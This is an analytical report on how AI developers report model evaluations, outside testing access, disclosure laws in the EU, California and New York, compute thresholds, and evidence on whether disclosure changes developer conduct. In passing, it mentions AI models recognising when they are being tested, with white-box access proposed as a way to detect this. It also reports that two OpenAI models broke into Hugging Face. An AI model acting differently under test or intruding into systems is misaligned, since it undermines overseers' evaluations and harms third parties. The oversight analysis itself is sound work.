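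The companies could fill some gaps in their reports by adopting one another's practices. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores, but none reported both.

Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unreliable because the experts took a harder form of the test, but the results overall are far more worrying than they appeared in the original chart. Google DeepMind could have added most of these figures without running any new tests.

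Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Some other companies had published no report, or too little about their chemical and biological tests to grade. The typical report of the time was therefore probably worse. Three reports on one kind of risk are a weak guide to the much longer cards of 2026, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

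### The Evaluation Cards database

Reuel and colleagues used their Evaluation Cards software to check about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations. They grouped these into 50,461 entries, each for one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring it. Of these entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, with 95.6% missing the maximum answer length and 93.9% the temperature. For tests of AI agents, which work through longer tasks with tools, no entry included the evaluation's plan or its limits.

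For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and someone else. The developers had supplied none of the basic details for these results, while the outsiders had supplied 16.6%. Part of this gap may come from how the results reached the database. Many outside results probably came straight from testing software, which can record settings automatically, while a developer's score may come from an announcement, with the settings in a separate document. A detail missing from the database may still have been published elsewhere, but a reader would have to look for it.

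The 96.5% figure is also a share of database entries, not of model reports, so a leaderboard that tested thousands of small models without recording the temperature would affect it far more than a single long system card. The database overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, and that party was often not the developer. Results that came only from developers were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The main problem is that readers usually have no second result for comparison, whoever reported the first.

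Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported scores by the same measure, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Among all the pairings with more than one reporter, the share is 7.2%, presumably because many of those reporters used different measures. The 51.9% figure therefore does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

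### Why honest testers disagree

A difference of more than 5% can arise without any misreporting, because the testers may have used different scaffolds, numbers of attempts or versions of the benchmark. Readers often can't check because so many settings are unreported.

Chance can also produce such a gap. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its expected score is 80%, but two testers with identical set-ups would get scores more than 5 points apart about 22% of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance.

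OpenAI announced that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI later measured 10%. This gap doesn't prove misreporting. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's original results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before release, confirmed that the public version was a different model.

Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 on 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. OpenAI's score of 25% would be 45 problems on the earlier set, and Epoch's score of 10% would be 29 on the later one. If the later set contained all the earlier problems, the choice of problems could not explain the whole gap, because the public model solved fewer in total, and differences in the model, the scaffold or the computing budget must also have contributed.

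### What outside re-testing adds

An outside tester can run every company's model in the same way, which developers rarely do when they compare their own models with rivals'. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that companies submit each model to an auditor at least a week before release. The auditor would test the model with the company's own scaffold and with a standard one, then publish both scores at launch. It would have several funders so that none had too much influence.

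Testing a model with both the company's scaffold and a standard one would be much more informative than testing it with only one. Suppose a company announces 85%, and the auditor gets 84% with the company's scaffold and 70% with the standard one. The company's figure is accurate, but customers who use a different scaffold should expect a lower score. If the auditor got only 70% with both, the company would need to explain the gap. The auditor would also need to confirm that the submitted model was nearly identical to the released one, which is difficult, according to the proposal.

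Re-testing can also help detect train-test overlap. Epoch AI withheld some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI for independent tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. If a model did much better on problems its developer had seen than on equally hard problems withheld from the developer, outsiders would have evidence of overlap without access to the training data.

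However, repeating a test does not make it a better measure. If a set of logic puzzles measures reasoning poorly, ten independent laboratories could all confirm a model's score without showing that the model reasons well.

### Who gets access before release

Outsiders can test most models once they are on sale, but that is too late to influence the decision to release them. Earlier access depends largely on agreements with the developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and METR has had early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also gave early versions of o3 to the UK's AI Security Institute and two other testing organisations, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

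Outside evaluators often work under terms that are too restrictive for a thorough test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The published results of external tests can also be brief. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts about 2 pages on external evaluations in the 122-page system card for Claude 4, compared with 36 on Anthropic's own tests for severe risks.

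The transparency index gives a company a point for disclosing these terms if it names its outside evaluators and discloses any payments and the conditions for publishing results. OpenAI named its evaluators for o3 but got no point because it did not disclose the terms or payments. IBM earned the point by explaining that it paid two security firms and that it could choose not to publish results from two leaderboards that tested its models early. IBM could therefore publish good results and withhold bad ones, but the disclosure lets readers take that into account.

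In September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter on the terms under which outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, an arrangement that the heads of several leading companies had already called for. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their methods, findings and access. METR's summary in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 might not have met the condition on editorial control, because Anthropic could edit the text, although METR approved the final version.

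Formal independence may not be enough if the company decides which evaluators to invite next time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the Forum's separate standard for independence, partly for this reason. He imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the company during the evaluation and fears losing the job and future access if his report is critical. He argues that AEF-1's check on employment does not cover pending job offers and that the standard cannot deal with the pressure to keep future access. A rule against job offers would be fairly easy to add. Future access is a harder problem, but a company could reduce it by guaranteeing an evaluator access to its next several models, whatever the findings.

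In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while the field faces questions about its independence and the state of its science. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also argues that a company can truthfully announce that independent experts tested its model even if those experts had little chance of finding a problem.

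Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability. One team has three days with a version that refuses dangerous requests, and would find the ability 30% of the time if it were there. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls only from 50% to 41%. A second team has two months with the safeguards switched off, and would find the ability 90% of the time if it were there. If this team finds nothing, the chance falls from 50% to 9%. (Both figures assume the teams never raise a false alarm.) The company could describe either result as "external testers found no dangerous capability".

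Evaluators need to disclose how long they had, which version of the model they tested and what they could do with it. In May 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued that evaluators should have deeper access than ordinary users, such as a model without safety filters and permission to train it further. If evaluators with that access can't draw out a dangerous ability, users with less access probably can't either. Evaluators need even deeper access to assess the risk from a stolen model, because a thief could modify it freely.

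Because models can recognise tests, Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They could then look for signs that the model had recognised a test even when its written reasoning did not mention it, though finding none would not prove that it hadn't.

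## What the law requires developers to disclose

Outside evaluators mostly depend on agreements with developers, but the law now requires some disclosure. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary framework. The thresholds in the table are the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

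| Regime | Who it covers | What it requires on capability and testing | Who receives it | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that offer them in the EU | Test methods and results; capabilities and limitations | AI Office on request; businesses that build on the model | From release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
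| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Also test criteria and metrics; a full risk report under the Code of Practice | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Notice within two weeks; risk report by release | The same |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | How the company sets thresholds for dangerous capability; summaries of risk assessments and results | The public; a state office for risks from internal use | By release; every three months for internal use | $1 million per violation |
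| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US federal framework | Developers that choose to take part | Access to the model for classified cybersecurity tests | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None for staying out |

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

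The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. European Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation, including its testing process and results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer must also give businesses that build products on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. This second duty is the broadest on capability in any of these laws, because it isn't limited to dangerous abilities. A company building a translation service could cite it when asking how well the model handles Portuguese.

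Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but not any test results. Models under free and open licences are exempt from the article's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised methods, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and report serious incidents. Their documentation must explain the evaluation's criteria, metrics, methods and results.

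The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how they can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers who don't sign to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way.

The chapter on transparency contains a Model Documentation Form, with fields for the model's architecture, size, intended uses, training process, data, computing and energy use. Each field shows whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. Most of the information describes how the company built the model rather than what the model can do.

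The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk and calls for much more information about capability. The developer must write a Safety and Security Model Report that describes the model's capabilities, the tests and their results, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report should include random samples of test inputs and outputs. This would be a clear improvement on the 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues graded, in which no company gave an example question. But the report goes to the AI Office, and the developer has to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

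### California and New York

SB 53 relies more on publication. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires any developer of a model above the threshold to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when it releases the model. The basic report gives the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, so it need not mention any tests. A developer with annual revenue over $500 million must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

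"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evade human control. The duty covers a developer's claims about reasoning, coding or medicine only if they bear on one of these behaviors.

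Even for catastrophic risk, a summary can be short. Suppose a large developer writes:

> We tested the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It did not reach any of our thresholds. An outside evaluator took part in the cyber tests.

This summary arguably covers the assessments, the results and the outside evaluators. It would score almost nothing under STREAM, because it doesn't include the name of a test, a score or the number of questions. The statute doesn't specify how detailed a summary has to be, though a court might demand more.

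SB 53 settles some arguments about missing and late cards. In April 2025, OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Under SB 53, which took effect the following January, that judgment wouldn't matter, because the duty to report depends on how much computing the training took. The report is due when a developer makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose of doing so is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release to partners who use the model in their own work can therefore trigger the duty. Use by the developer's own staff doesn't trigger it, but large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months.

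New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the same thresholds as California's law and requires the same transparency report. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement every two years covering matters such as ownership and contact details, but not capability.

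New York's Department of Financial Services, which will enforce much of the law, can add reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require developers to report the number of questions and a margin of error for every test they summarise. California's law gives no agency a similar general power to add to the transparency report.

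### The federal framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Officials must also develop classified tests of cyber capability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

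Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, administers the tests. The framework therefore depends on measured capability rather than computing power, but the public can't see the measurements or the threshold. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were also withholding details of the framework.

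### Computing as a stand-in for capability

California and New York define a frontier model by the computing used to train it. The EU starts from capability but, in the Act as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has enough of it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate for pretraining is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Three invented models show how the thresholds apply:

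| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California and New York threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards N. If the largest model in the table used 50 billion parameters per token, training it would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

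The formula leaves out training after pretraining, which the California and New York laws count. A developer that spent 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and be covered. A start-up that adapts another company's huge model with little additional computing would not be covered, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the threshold.

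The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate before training whether the law will apply. A developer couldn't check a threshold based on test scores until the model existed, and the result would depend on the scaffold, the number of attempts and other testing choices. But outsiders can't calculate the compute if the developer keeps the number of parameters and training tokens secret.

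The amount of computing used in training is also an unreliable guide to capability. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations could match an older one trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶. Only the older model would exceed California's threshold, although the two would be equally capable. A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. In Jain's study, the same model scored much higher when it used more reasoning effort.

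A threshold can also miss a small model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. EU rules are more flexible, because a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

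California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider how early and how simply developers can tell whether they are covered, and whether others can verify their answer. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### "High-impact capabilities" and "superintelligence"

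The EU's computing threshold is based on the concept of "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, instead compares AI with people. It defines superintelligence as AI whose mental abilities "match or exceed" those of people in many areas, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

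The EU's standard changes as the technology advances. A model that matched the best in 2026 might be far behind them in 2028 and no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, even if its abilities had not changed. This makes sense for a law meant to supervise the leading models, but the standard is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A comparison with people changes less over time, which suits a permanent ban, but it raises the same problems as definitions of AGI. The sponsors' summary does not specify which people, which tasks or how many tasks.

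It also matters whether a ban covers systems that "match" human ability or only those that "exceed" it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as banning systems that exceed human cognitive ability. On the Levels of AGI scale, a general system could "match" people at level 2, where it equals the median skilled adult on most tasks, while one that exceeded everybody would be at level 5. Developers would need to know which was illegal, since individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

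The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason, which opposes the bill, points out in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate such research, so the bill would seem to ban models already in use. The ban could also discourage disclosure. Anthropic's published threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and a company that reported reaching it might be providing evidence of a crime.

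The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against AI systems that repeatedly design better ones. Legislators would then not have to define human-level intelligence, but they would still have to specify how much of the design work an AI system may do.

### Which definitions a developer must publish

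California and New York require large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For example, a company must explain how it decides that a model could help someone make a weapon. The company can choose its own definition, and neither law prohibits vague words such as "significantly". New York's law requires a description "in detail", a phrase that does not appear in California's.

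The EU's Code of Practice is stricter on this point. Signatories must define measurable levels of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities. But developers don't have to publish their full frameworks, so the AI Office may be the only outsider able to judge whether the levels are clear.

None of these laws requires a developer to define "intelligence", "reasoning" or "AGI", even if it uses those words to sell a model. The AI Act comes closest because it requires developers to inform business customers about a model's capabilities and limitations, but a developer could do this by describing what the model does well and badly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Neither prohibition covers a claim like "our most intelligent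 model", although false advertising laws still apply.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can also restrict access to the EU market.

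The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers received them. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. A developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

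On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers the Commission's public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents to be new. No fine or recall seems to have followed by early December.

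The maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in California. A company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, or 3% of its turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Only large developers face these penalties in California and New York, so a smaller developer that fails to publish the basic transparency report breaks the law but does not risk the fine.

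In both California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries of critical safety incidents in 2027, and New York must do so in 2028.

The state laws could also face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but the order alone does not override state laws.

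The federal government has been more forceful with developers than its voluntary framework suggests. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. A developer might reasonably conclude that refusing a voluntary test would be risky, but would not know what result the government wanted.

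### Public disclosure or confidential filing

In SB 53, California's legislature argued that publication improves accountability, competition and public trust, and that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient. It kept incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports confidential because releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. In public documents, developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

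A regulator can see information that no company would publish, such as a model's full architecture or its answers to questions about weapons. Secrecy also keeps the NSA's questions out of training data, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold for hacking ability is far too high.

When a developer publishes its results, many more people can check them for mistakes. Reed and colleagues could show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was at or above expert level on several tests because Google had published the model's scores. Regulators may also miss things that publication reveals. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reports. His complaint supports faster reporting to regulators as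 much as it supports publication, but without the post, the EU might have found out even later.

In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House objected that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". That worry is reasonable for reviews that could delay a release, but it is a much less persuasive argument against requiring developers to publish the number of questions on a test they have already run.

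Developers could publish most facts about how they ran a test and file the dangerous details confidentially. A regulator with both versions could then check whether the public summary was fair. For example, a developer might report publicly that a model "did not reach our threshold", while the confidential file shows that the model passed four of five tests and that staff disagreed about the fifth. The summary might be literally true, but the regulator could ask the developer to add those facts. Under SB 53, California could also consider whether the summary was misleading, but it doesn't routinely receive the full assessments of released models that would reveal the problem.

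## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Lawmakers who require developers to disclose more usually hope for better products as well as fuller documents. In response, a developer could publish more about tests it already runs, for instance by reporting the number of attempts behind a score. It could also measure better, perhaps by hiring experts for a human baseline, or build and release models differently, for instance by delaying a launch after a worrying result. Most of the evidence is about publishing more, because anyone can count what a document contains. Few studies have looked for changes in how models are built and released, which matter most to the public.

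### How disclosure could work or backfire

Rivalry gives a company a reason to improve any number that appears next to its competitors' numbers. When xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it announced that the model matched GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of nine benchmarks. Both scored 61, and Grok 4.5 had scored 56. SpaceXAI said in *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) that the rivals' figures came from their own system cards or from public leaderboards. This kind of competition does little to reward a company for reporting its margin of error.

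Buyers may want more detail. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers said they took part in the ranking because customers had asked about transparency. In the 2025 edition, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has much more reason to read the documents than a person using a free chatbot, and it can pay someone to do so.

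In June 2026, a reader of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 publicised its passage about safeguards that users could not see. Two days later, Anthropic was sending the affected requests to another model. The timing suggests that disclosure and the outside criticism it drew changed the product, although Anthropic may have had other reasons.

Legal liability can encourage or discourage disclosure. A developer that has to publish accurate results risks a penalty for hiding bad ones, but a published admission can help someone sue. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule if the information would expose it to a larger penalty under copyright or privacy law. California's law on disclosing training data, AB 2013, carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

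Disclosure can also make reports worse. If everyone watches one benchmark, a developer can train its model on similar questions and raise the score without improving much else. The developer can also leave out unflattering results. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one and has an even chance of scoring higher on each of ten tests. On average it will score higher on five. If the developer publishes only those five, the new model will seem to have improved on every test.

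Boilerplate is another risk. In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers may treat a proposed standard as the most they should disclose rather than the least. A company that already publishes more than the standard requires could then cut back and still claim to meet it.

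### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record of what developers publish. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.7 in December 2025.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that these disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The rest could come from a different set of companies, newer models or documents the first search missed.

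This is good evidence that companies will publish more if asked, but some of the new information was easy to disclose. Several companies clarified that they had not used outside workers to produce training data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, changed 36 and kept only 9. Many of the new indicators were stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms. The companies also changed, but six appear in all three editions:

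| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

(Wan and colleagues also give lower 2025 scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta. The table uses the scores that match the changes they report.)

The average for these six companies fell by 11 points, compared with 17 for the whole index, so the change of companies explains about a third of the overall fall. Stricter indicators must explain some of the rest, but how much is unknown.

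Some companies began disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to train its leading model. In 2025, it gave neither figure for the model's successor. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta had said that it used 16,000 chips of a particular type, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and total hours of use, and it published no technical report. Wan and colleagues connect these changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market.

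A developer has to disclose again for every new model, so a gain in one year can easily disappear in the next. But IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, so market pressure doesn't force every company to become more secretive.

In 2024, companies in the index for the second time scored only 1 point higher than newcomers. A larger gap might have suggested that the index itself caused that year's improvement, but this is a weak test because the newcomers also knew all 100 indicators in advance and had volunteered to take part.

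In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. A year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested new versions of those systems and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of these women.

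This audit is some of the best evidence that outside disclosure can change an AI product. The companies had a specific fault to fix, and the auditors could measure it without the companies' help. But the companies could have tuned their systems to the published set of photos, and five companies are a small sample.

### Are open companies open because of disclosure schemes?

In the 2025 index, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. A company that writes its own report can reveal things that no search would find, such as its organisation chart. But companies that agree to write one may also be more open to begin with.

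Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log or downloadable model, so it shouldn't matter who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own still earned more of these points, 4.6 out of 6 compared with 3.5, a gap of 18 percentage points. If the six indicators were typical, existing openness would account for about 18 points of the 29-point gap in total scores, and writing the report for about 11. Six indicators are too few for a precise estimate, but self-selection probably explains a large part of the difference.

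The evidence that the EU Code of Practice had an effect is weaker. Its signatories scored 11.2 points more than other companies, counting xAI, which signed only part of it. Without IBM, the gap would be about 4 points. The Code also came out in July 2025, after the companies had prepared their reports, so it can hardly have caused the gap. However, it may have affected Google's safety framework, to which Google added harmful manipulation, a risk the Code also lists.

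### Experiments with model documentation

Hugging Face hosts far more models than the leading companies release, which makes it a better place for experiments. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on the site. As of October 2022, about 43% of the site's models had a card, but those models received 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation.

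The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. They added the cards in two batches and measured downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

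Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they added the second batch only a week later, so the holiday fell in the three weeks after each. The mixed result could easily be due to chance. If cards attract users, developers have a commercial reason to write them. But the experiment measured what users did, so it does not show that any developer improved its measurements or changed a model.

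Tools seem to affect what developers write. Of the 32,111 model cards, 639 had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software apparently wrote 542 of those automatically. Without those, the share would have been about 0.3% instead of 2%.

Calling a file a "model card" has much less effect on what developers disclose. Hugging Face uses that name for every model's description file, but *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* found that these files contained about as much information as description files on GitHub that never mentioned model cards.

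The same researchers tested DocML, a tool that shows the sections of a model card beside the code while someone builds a model. It explains each section, links to good examples and warns the user if any section is still empty at the end. Sixteen people who had built models before had to improve a model and its faulty card, half of them with the tool.

DocML may have prompted some people to cover ethics, a neglected subject. Three of its eight users added a section on ethics, and none of the other eight participants did. If the tool had no effect, there would still be a 10% chance of all three being in the DocML group. A technical fault also kept the tool from one of the three until near the end. DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three errors in each card, and DocML users corrected 9 of 24, compared with 10 of 24 in the other group.

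More recent cards may be more complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards included evaluation metrics. The earlier study's figure was 15%, but the two studies chose and assessed cards differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even in the earlier study, 47% of the 100 most popular cards had an evaluation section.

### What changed after new rules and disclosures

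California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but its effect on model cards is hard to see. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that developers whose cards already contained the required information would comply without doing more. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described publishing test results in a model card or system card as common practice. Anthropic's cards grew from 122 pages for Claude 4 in May 2025 to 319 pages for a release in June 2026, but they were already long before the law, and newer models may need more tests. No study seems to have graded cards from before and after January 2026 by the same criteria.

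The law had a clearer effect on a different kind of document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Anthropic promises there, in almost the same words as SB 53, to explain any material update within 30 days. The framework lists changes over four versions since December 2025, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check whether the list is accurate.

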